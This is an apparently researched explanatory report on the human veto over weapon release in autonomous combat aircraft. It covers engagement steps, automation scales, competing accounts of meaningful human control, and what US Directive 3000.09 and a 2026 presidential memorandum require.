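# The human veto over lethal force in autonomous combat aircraft

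## What is an autonomous combat aircraft, and when can a person stop it from firing?

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed, reusable, armed aircraft whose software chooses how to fly and fight within the orders people give it. Several countries have flown prototypes, and the United States has ordered two types into production. The US Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (July 2026) that these aircraft would not use weapons autonomously and that a human operator would make every decision to release a weapon.

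That reserved authority is the human veto. It lets a person prevent a weapon release, either by withholding an approval the aircraft needs or by stopping the release in time. These two kinds of veto have opposite results when the radio link fails, so it matters which one an air force has built.

### Drones, uncrewed jets and missiles

The Predator and the Reaper, the armed drones that became familiar over Afghanistan, fly under remote control. A crew on the ground, often on another continent, steers the aircraft, watches its camera feeds and fires its weapons. Such a drone may have some automated functions, such as returning to base after a malfunction. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, noted that the drones then in service depended on a person for the final decision to fire.

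No one flies an autonomous combat aircraft by hand. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22, a crewed US fighter, directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which the jet's own software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks these were. The flight shows that one pilot can direct such a jet from another aircraft's cockpit, but without those details we can't tell how much the software had to work out for itself.

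*Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on how it intends to divide the work between human and software. A human may set the overall strategy, select and rank the targets and choose the weapon, while the software handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. DARPA wrote "may", so this division is a design choice that a later designer could change.

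A homing missile also steers itself. After launch it follows its target with its own sensor, and no person controls it for the last part of the flight. But a person or a machine has already picked the target, and the missile flies only once. An autonomous combat aircraft can stay in the air for hours, meet targets that nobody foresaw at take-off, and return with its weapons unfired. A veto is practical for an aircraft because it can keep flying without firing.

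Six aircraft come up often in this field. The first two belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the US Air Force's effort to build uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force wants 500 of these uncrewed jets ready for combat by 2032 and about 1,000 eventually.

- YFQ-42A Vengeance (General Atomics, United States): carries missiles in an internal bay and fired its first in November 2026, as Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) reported.
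- YFQ-44A Fury (Anduril, United States): carries its missiles under the wings and in July 2026 became the first American CCA to fire one.
- MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Boeing, for Australia): hit a "fighter-class target drone" with a missile in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2026).
- Kizilelma (Baykar, Turkey): launched two Turkish-made air-to-air missiles in late 2025, one of them at a real target drone.
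- GJ-11 (Hongdu, China): a stealthy attack aircraft that China intends to pair with its crewed J-20 fighter.
- S-70 Okhotnik (Sukhoi, Russia): a heavy flying-wing aircraft that Russia intends to pair with its crewed Su-57 fighter.

### Fighting at a distance and fighting close in

Air combat within visual range and air combat beyond it put different demands on whoever holds the veto. Within visual range, in a dogfight, the two aircraft turn around each other, each manoeuvring to aim its weapons at the other. Moscioni, who trained as a US Navy pilot, describes this as a problem of range, angles and closure (how fast the gap between the aircraft is shrinking), which the pilot has to solve while staying within the aircraft's limits. A good shot may last only a moment. Flying and shooting are so closely linked that a person who approves only the shot is approving one instant in a manoeuvre that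 the software has controlled throughout.

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a one-against-one contest in a simulator, a software agent decisively beat a highly skilled human fighter pilot. But the contest tested only flying and shooting. The software did not have to deal with bad sensor data or uncertain identities, or decide whether the other aircraft was a lawful target.

Beyond visual range, each side fires missiles at targets it can detect only with sensors. The aircraft's relative positions change less abruptly than in close combat, and there is usually more time to decide whether to fire. However, the person deciding can't identify the target by eye. They see a symbol on a display, labelled by a computer or another crew, and must rely on that label being correct when they approve a shot.

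The first American aircraft will mostly fight in this second way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* quoted a service spokesperson as saying weapons work on both types was focused on the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for use beyond visual range.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a crewed fighter is flying with an uncrewed jet well ahead of it, and something appears in front of them. A long-range shot then goes through roughly these steps.

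1. Detect. A radar or heat sensor picks up an object. The sensor may sit on the uncrewed jet, on the fighter or on some other aircraft that shares its data.
2. Track. Software links one detection to the next and works out where the object is, where it is heading and how fast. People rarely intervene in this step, and rarely need to.
3. Identify. Is it hostile, friendly or civilian? Friendly military aircraft answer a coded radio query, but the absence of an answer proves little, because an enemy and a friend with a broken transponder are equally silent. Software also weighs the object's radar emissions, its route and reports from others. A person can challenge the label here, and this is the best place to catch a mistake.
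4. Assign a weapon. Someone or something decides which aircraft will fire, with which missile, and at which target first. A person can still change the plan or drop it.
5. Authorise. A person gives or refuses permission to fire. If the system requires a yes, its absence ends the matter here.
6. Launch. The jet may first have to close the distance or turn into position, so seconds or longer can pass between permission and release. During that gap a person can still cancel, provided that the message arrives. Once the missile has left the aircraft, the veto is over.
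7. Guide. On a long shot, an aircraft usually sends the missile updates on the target's position until the missile's own radar takes over. Cutting off the updates may spoil the shot. It does not make the missile harmless, since the missile's radar may still find something to home on, and a person cannot count on calling it back.
8. Assess. Sensors and people work out whether the missile hit. For the first target this comes too late. It does bear on the decision to fire again.

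In real engagements, steps overlap or repeat, and a label may change after somebody has assigned a weapon. The order still shows where a person can influence the outcome. A veto at step 5 can correct an error made at step 3 only if the person can notice the error, and by then the system has presented the object as a target.

The July 2026 shot by the YFQ-44A covered only part of this chain. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Anduril executive, who said that the software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft then fired. The missile was real but the target was digital, so there was no unknown aircraft that anyone could misidentify. The test was good evidence that an operator's order can reach the aircraft and produce a launch, but it did not test how well a person could judge whether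 to give that order.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for a person's place in this sequence is the "loop", meaning the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch gave definitions that many later writers have followed in substance:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can do both by itself, under an operator who can override it.
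- With a human out of the loop, the weapon does both without human input or interaction.

Air defence systems already offered examples in 2012. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, sent its operator a recommended response within a split second of detecting a threat. The operator then had to decide at once whether to give the command to fire, so there was a human in the loop. Published accounts disagreed about the American C-RAM, a gun that destroys incoming rockets and mortar rounds and had been in service for years. A Human Rights Watch report quoted the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who wrote that the operator really held only a veto and had half a second to use it. The report also cited a US Army publication in which a human operator certifies the target, which would put a human in the loop.

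The categories have a further weakness, which Human Rights Watch saw. It counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, on the ground that supervision can be so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. An organisation that campaigns for a ban has a reason to draw that boundary wide. But the logic holds for anybody: half a second to object is very little, and a label such as "on the loop" does not tell the reader how much time there is. (Governments have their own legal categories, which do not map neatly onto these.)

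The same machine could also fall into two categories depending on a setting. South Korea's SGR-1, an armed sentry robot tested along the border with North Korea, could not fire without a human command, according to Human Rights Watch. But an engineering journal cited by Human Rights Watch reported that the robot also had an automatic mode. The same could be true of an uncrewed jet, because it runs on software.

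### The 1978 scale

Engineers had a finer ruler long before this debate. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and how to share the work between the operator and a computer. Their report, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, is the origin of a ten-level scale of automation. The original table ran to three pages, and later authors nearly always print a condensed version. In substance it runs as follows:

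1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and afterwards always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
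9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5, the aircraft cannot fire until a person approves, which researchers call "management by consent". At level 6, it fires unless a person stops it in time, which they call "management by exception". At level 7 and above, the person has no veto and can learn about the shot only after it has happened.

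A single level of automation cannot describe a whole aircraft. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A jet might fly itself at level 7 or higher, sort radar tracks with hardly any human involvement, and still need a person's approval to launch a weapon (level 5). So an air force can truthfully call the same aircraft highly autonomous and unable to fire without permission.

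### What silence does

Suppose two identical jets are flying, the first set to prior approval and the second to the power to stop. Each has detected what its software labels an enemy fighter and reported this to its supervising pilot. The second jet will fire in ten seconds if it receives no reply. An enemy then jams the radio, causing a lost link, which means the aircraft can no longer exchange data with the person supervising it.

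Because of the jamming, the first jet receives no approval and does not fire. If it had correctly labeled its target as an enemy fighter, that fighter escapes and may later shoot at somebody. The second jet receives no veto, so it fires after ten seconds. If its target was actually a friendly aircraft, the pilot who could see the mistake had no way to stop the shot.

A pilot may fail to respond because communications are jammed, or because they are dodging a missile, looking at another screen, or unsure. An aircraft that needs prior approval will hold its fire in all of these cases, whereas one that fires unless the pilot stops it will go ahead. If the pilot responds late, an approval may still allow a delayed shot, but a veto comes too late to prevent one.

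A designer could reduce the difference between the two jets by programming the second to hold fire whenever it detects that the link is down. This would address jamming but not a distracted pilot, because the link would still be working.

Prior approval can also become a weaker check if a person gives it early. A commander could authorise the first jet, before take-off, to attack any aircraft of a certain type inside a certain area during the next hour. This is delegation, which means giving the aircraft authority in advance to fire within stated limits of place, time and target type. A jet with this authority no longer needs the radio to fire, so jamming will not stop it. A person has approved the attack, but only for a category of targets and before anyone has seen the aircraft that the missile will hit.

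## When does a human veto amount to meaningful control?

A pilot who approves one missile shot and a commander who approves an hour of shots before take-off both hold a veto, but either may approve without understanding what the missiles will hit. A stronger standard, usually called "meaningful human control", requires human involvement in an attack to be informed, timely and effective rather than a formality. People who accept this standard disagree about what it demands, including for arrangements that an air force might well choose for an uncrewed jet.

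### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns to limit the harm weapons do. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation. The ministry thought this would be legal if the software properly assessed what the law of war requires.

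On a loose reading, the promise to Parliament would cover even that second aircraft. Article 36 pointed out that some person always sets some limits on a mission, and said that this is clearly not enough. It asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with at least these parts:

- Information. The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason this object has come up as a target, the purpose of the mission, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
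- Action. A person has to do something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

If each shot counts as an attack, the action requirement rules out a veto that is only a power to stop, because a jet that fires unless somebody objects needs no positive act from a person. The information requirement also rules out some forms of prior approval. Article 36 (2015) later said that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instructions.

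The phrase soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were reading it variously as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. An air force can have one kind of control without another. If it has tested its jet thoroughly and can order it home, it has some control over the weapon system, even if nobody considers any particular shot.

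### What the person approving has to know

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, began with the weapons that armed forces already use. A definition that condemned weapons long accepted as ordinary, they reasoned, could not show what was new about autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, arrived at three components:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
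2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to make sure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that people can control it effectively.

To show what the first two exclude, they describe a person in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb comes on. A human fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences, so the control is "far from meaningful".

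Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot shooting beyond visual range exercises meaningful control, even though sensors and processors supply everything the pilot knows about the target, the pilot may have only seconds to decide, and a computer then guides the missile. They reason that the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the overall situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. In their view, the information can come from a machine, provided that the pilot can reason with it.

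Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group critical of autonomous weapons. ICRAC wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone. The first reply is convincing, but the second works less well for an uncrewed jet, which may search for an hour before it fires. A person could call off the attack at any point in that hour, even if the missile can't be recalled after launch.

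The two analysts did not claim that states should adopt the concept. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) published their paper and told governments a month later, in April 2015, that describing these components did not settle whether the concept was useful or necessary.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, wanted an account of meaningful human control that engineers could design to. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) draws on the debate about free will, in which John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A person under the influence of a potent drug still causes things to happen, but good reasons for stopping no longer have much effect on what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven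 applied this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, which they call tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts in the world that bear on those reasons. If the commander would no longer want an attack because children have arrived at the target, the system must not attack. A correct result on the day does not prove that the system meets this condition, because it must also be true that the system would have behaved differently if the facts had been different.

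In one example, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It labels the test pictures correctly only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would call a husky in snow a wolf. Software that identifies aircraft could fail in a similar way. If every hostile jet in its training data flew in from the east, it might learn the direction instead of the aircraft, and then label a friendly fighter returning from the east as hostile.

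The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able both to understand what it can do and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how everybody can act in good faith and still fail to meet this condition. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility needed to prevent an accident.

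Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. The reasons the system tracks may even be those of its designers or of lawmakers. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because he or she controls it. Designers applying the account still have to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to make the account easier to apply by resolving an ambiguity in it.

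### Limits that people set in advance

A person can also exercise control by restricting what the weapon is free to do. This is the main concern of Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They start from the fact that something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They recommend combining three sorts of control to make up for this:

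- Limits on the weapon: which types of target it may attack, over what area, for how long and with what effects, and how it shuts down if something fails.
- Limits on the environment: using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- Supervision: a person watches the weapon at work and can step in.

Together these should give the user reasonable certainty about what the weapon will do in that place. The user must also exercise real judgement over the use of force in the specific attack. A weapon that attacks only tanks raises fewer worries than one that attacks a wider range of vehicles, some of which civilians may drive. A shorter flight over a smaller area leaves less time and space for conditions to differ from what the planners assumed.

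Boulanin and colleagues don't think supervision can be the only safeguard in most situations. They cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who worked out how many people a robotic system needs if it is to operate safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One uncrewed jet with one payload would need three people, and two jets with one payload each would need five. A jet that flies itself well may need less watching than this rule implies, but the formula is still hard to reconcile with a plan in which one pilot supervises several uncrewed jets while flying a fighter.

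### Who controls an air strike?

Before an ordinary strike on a fixed target, commanders, lawyers and staff officers choose and approve the target. The pilot then flies there, and sensor pods and computers find the aim point and guide the bomb. As Horowitz and Scharre observe, the pilot may be responsible for carrying out the mission but not for selecting the target.

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, used this practice to argue, in a 2019 *Global Policy* article that Boulanin and colleagues draw on, that many people share control over an attack. They exercise it at different steps of a long targeting process, much of it before take-off. The person who makes the final click may therefore have little of that control. If a pilot bombs a building at coordinates supplied by a headquarters, staff there have already made most of the judgement about whether it is a lawful target.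 A rule that required only a human click would not cover the decisions that matter most, and an air force could comply with it while planning carelessly.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Mark Roorda holds that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with no operator involved in the attack itself, so long as commanders have properly followed a targeting procedure such as NATO's. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold instead that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

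The best reason for a late decision is that facts change after planning ends. A house stops being a military target once enemy soldiers leave it, and civilians can walk up to a target that was isolated an hour earlier. For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues accept that many people share control but insist that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two camps. They agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person to be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that following today's procedures would give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. They quote former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before sending out such a weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place,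 the chance of an enemy tampering with it, the training of its operators, and whether anyone could switch it off immediately.

Ekelhof's point fits strikes on buildings better than air combat. Headquarters cannot select in advance an enemy fighter that appears halfway through a patrol. Planners can set the rules for engaging it, but a person or a machine has to identify it on the spot. Control therefore depends much more on the final decision in the air-to-air missions for which the US Air Force is preparing its first CCAs than in a planned strike.

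### An informed pilot, an unchecked symbol and a patrol box

In the easiest case, a pilot approves each shot after seeing full sensor data. For example, an uncrewed jet flying ahead detects an aircraft. The pilot sees the detected aircraft's radar track, route and emissions, its failure to answer the identification query, and the positions of friendly aircraft, and then approves firing one missile.

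This case meets Article 36's requirements, provided that the pilot also understands the mission and the weapon and will be accountable for the shot. It is close to the beyond-visual-range example that Horowitz and Scharre accept. It also passes the tracking test, because if the object had been an airliner on a normal route, the data would probably have shown it and the pilot would have refused. The ICRC (2021) describes the user of an autonomous weapon as someone who does not choose, or even know, the specific target. Here the pilot chooses it, so for this shot the jet is not working as an autonomous weapon in that sense. Only ICRAC's demand for full awareness clearly rules the case out, and it would also rule out most crewed air combat.

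The pilot Horowitz and Scharre had in mind was aboard the aircraft that fired. A pilot supervising an uncrewed jet relies on the data it sends over the radio link, so the comparison holds only if the link delivers comparable data in time to use it.

Without the data, the pilot sees only a red symbol, a range and a button marked "approve", and cannot check what the symbol represents. The pilot still gives prior approval, but would approve a mislabelled airliner as readily as an enemy bomber. As in the light bulb example, the pilot performs the act that Article 36 requires without the necessary information, even though the display is better.

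It matters who produced the label. If the crew of a radar aircraft identified the target and vouch for it, the pilot is relying on other people's judgement, as soldiers constantly do. Horowitz and Scharre accept this and hold the people who made the identification responsible for it. If software alone produced the label, no person has judged whether the object is a target.

Even then, the system could in principle meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. The software might identify aircraft reliably in all the situations it is likely to face, and the commander who deployed it might understand its limits and accept responsibility. The engineers and the commander would then be the ones in control. The pilot's approval would add no check on whether the aircraft had been correctly identified, and an air force would be wrong to describe that approval as the main safeguard.

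A veto still has some value when the pilot does not check the targets. The pilot may have heard on the radio that a ceasefire has begun, or may see forty hostile symbols over an empty sea and conclude that the software has failed. Either is a good reason to refuse an attack that a jet needing no approval would have carried out.

Accounts of meaningful control disagree most about the patrol box, in which a commander gives a jet authority for one hour to fire on one type of aircraft inside a set area. The commander doesn't know which aircraft the jet will hit, or exactly where or when, so the arrangement fits the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon.

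Whether the commander has meaningful control depends largely on what counts as one attack. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because from that moment anything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger. By this definition, the commander has taken a positive action to start the attack, as Article 36 requires. But Article 36 also says that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. Calling the whole hour a single attack would not remove that need, because the second aircraft to enter the box may be in a quite different situation from the first.

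Supporters of the patrol box have a precedent in automated defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, which at least 30 countries operate, by Horowitz and Scharre's count. People set the rules for these systems, switch them on, supervise them and turn them off, but do not approve each target. Horowitz and Scharre regard this as meaningful control. The precedent applies to a patrol box only while the link works, because once it fails nobody can turn the jet off. The jet would then also fail the tracking test, since it would keep attacking for the rest of the hour even if the commander wanted it to stop after twenty minutes.

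The time and area that a human approval covers also matter. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes judging meaningful human control by time, geography and discernment. Permission to attack for ten minutes over a stretch of sea closed to civil traffic, against a type of aircraft that only the enemy flies, would do well on all three, while permission for an hour over a busy coast, against a type that a neutral neighbour also flies, would do badly. Meaningful control is harder still with ground targets, because the commander has to weigh likely civilian harm against military advantage without knowing where the weapon will strike or who will be nearby.

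### Is the phrase too vague to apply?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". It would shift the argument to what "meaningful" means while giving the impression that the matter was settled. For example, two governments could both endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether to allow the patrol box.

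Defenders of the concept mostly concede this and try to supply the missing content. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, acknowledge that international consensus stops at this point, and treat the phrase as a placeholder that still needs to be defined. Cook's three factors are one attempt to define it. Sharkey makes another in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which adapts the graded levels of automation from engineering research and assesses each one by what psychologists know about human reasoning.

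A rule of war can be vague and still be workable. The law already forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and commanders and lawyers apply that rule even though, as Article 36 noted in 2013, nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive. Meaningful human control is also vaguer in some cases than in others. The standard is fairly clear for the pilot who can't check the symbol, but it offers little guidance on how long a patrol box may last.

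*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) lists meaningful human control among the possible safeguards, alongside limits on design and oversight throughout a system's life. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, goes further and argues that the term should replace the language of the "loop". The paper objects that the loop sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement, and that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process it covers. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only keeping a safe distance.

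DiNapoli finds the same problem in the CCA. Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, said in 2022 that the pilot of the crewed fighter would be "calling plays" for the uncrewed aircraft. It is unclear whether that puts the pilot in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, would consider a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to ask how far people keep control over the whole system, and to secure that control by various means at different stages of development and use. He contends that the department already applies such a standard piecemeal, although the United States has not expressly adopted one.

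## Do any rules require a human veto?

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot. It sets a looser standard of human judgment and requires senior officials to review some weapons. The law of armed conflict does not mention a veto either, but some of the duties it places on the people who plan and carry out attacks are hard to meet without one.

### What Directive 3000.09 says about people

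The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) held that the revision did not radically change it. The revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't specify what level of human judgment is appropriate. A US government white paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term and said there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level could vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Human judgment in this sense includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, as well as control of the trigger, so a commander who sends a jet on patrol with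 authority to attack by itself has already exercised some judgment.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

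The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, used "human operator" where the 2023 definition uses "operator". The meaning is the same, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

Even in a semi-autonomous weapon, the most restrictive category, software may find, track and identify possible targets, present them to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects and decide when to fire, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. A pilot could select an enemy fighter, then let the jet manoeuvre for two minutes and time the shot itself.

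The operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a model of aircraft does not count as one. The jet is therefore still semi-autonomous if the operator permits it to attack "those four fighters", but not if it may attack any fighter of that model.

### Which category an uncrewed jet falls into

Applied to the arrangements an air force might choose, the definitions give roughly these results:

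| Arrangement | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot approves each target, and the jet has no other way of firing | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A pilot selects one enemy formation, and the jet decides the order and timing of its shots | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The jet selects a target and fires unless a pilot stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
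| The jet attacks one type of aircraft inside a patrol box, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| The jet can switch between prior approval and firing by itself | Autonomous | Yes, unless the second mode serves only exempt uses |

The rule on switchable jets addresses the same problem as with the South Korean sentry robot, where a setting can turn one kind of weapon into another. A jet can skip review as a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work as an autonomous one. Commanders in the field may not modify it to work that way without specific approval.

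The 2012 version expressly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications failed, the system would not select and attack targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 text has no such sentence, but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons still has much of the same effect, since a jet that began choosing its own targets after losing contact would no longer be semi-autonomous. Its makers could still build it, but they would need senior approval.

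The directive is less clear about a jet that fires unless somebody objects. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement even when the weapon system fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a jet that fires when it receives no objection within ten seconds, even if its link is jammed, is not operator-supervised, because jamming can stop the operator from intervening. The Pentagon may interpret the definition less strictly.

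The directive also does little to rule out a pilot approving a red symbol without being able to check it. To support informed decisions, it requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, with the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not require the display to show the evidence for a target's identity. A separate clause calls for data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be engineers on the ground.

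### The senior review and how to avoid it

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces can field it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

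At the first stage, these officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intend or, if it cannot, will stop or prompt for more input. By the second stage, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

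This procedure is the best evidence that the directive does not require a human to approve each shot. Officials would not need a process for approving weapons that fire without further human input if the policy forbade them. Michael Horowitz, who had co-written the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when the revision came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive also does not treat holding fire as the safe default. Under its glossary, the risk of unintended engagements must be acceptable while the weapon still does its job, and this does not mean "never engaging targets".

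Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, although they still go through the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
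- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as some electronic jamming does.

An uncrewed jet could plausibly use both defensive exemptions. Suppose it flies beside a crewed fighter and shoots down missiles aimed at either of them, while the fighter's pilot can call it off. It is defending a crewed aircraft when it protects the fighter and an uncrewed vehicle when it protects itself. In the second case, the directive does not require the attack to be sudden or massed.

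An incoming missile is clearly materiel, but it is much less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter also counts. If it does, the exemption could cover a good deal of air combat, since an air force can easily describe a shot at an approaching fighter as self-defence.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver and to report each year, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Both provisions help legislators find out about a weapon that fires without prior approval, but neither prevents such a weapon from being fielded.

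### The update that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review of the directive every year. Searches of news coverage up to December found no report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so any changes from the 2023 text are unknown.

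A new version of Directive 3000.09 may nonetheless exist. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that in April the Pentagon approved, without public disclosure, a targeting doctrine that anticipates AI starting actions under human monitoring. But the law requires the department to tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it, so an update would be hard to keep from Congress for long.

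NSPM-11 neither requires nor forbids a human veto. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure their systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to being able to stop a system than to having to approve its actions in advance. The updated directive must also respect the chain of command. The Pentagon could meet all these requirements by keeping the directive's 2023 wording or by making it easier to field jets that fire unless a person objects.

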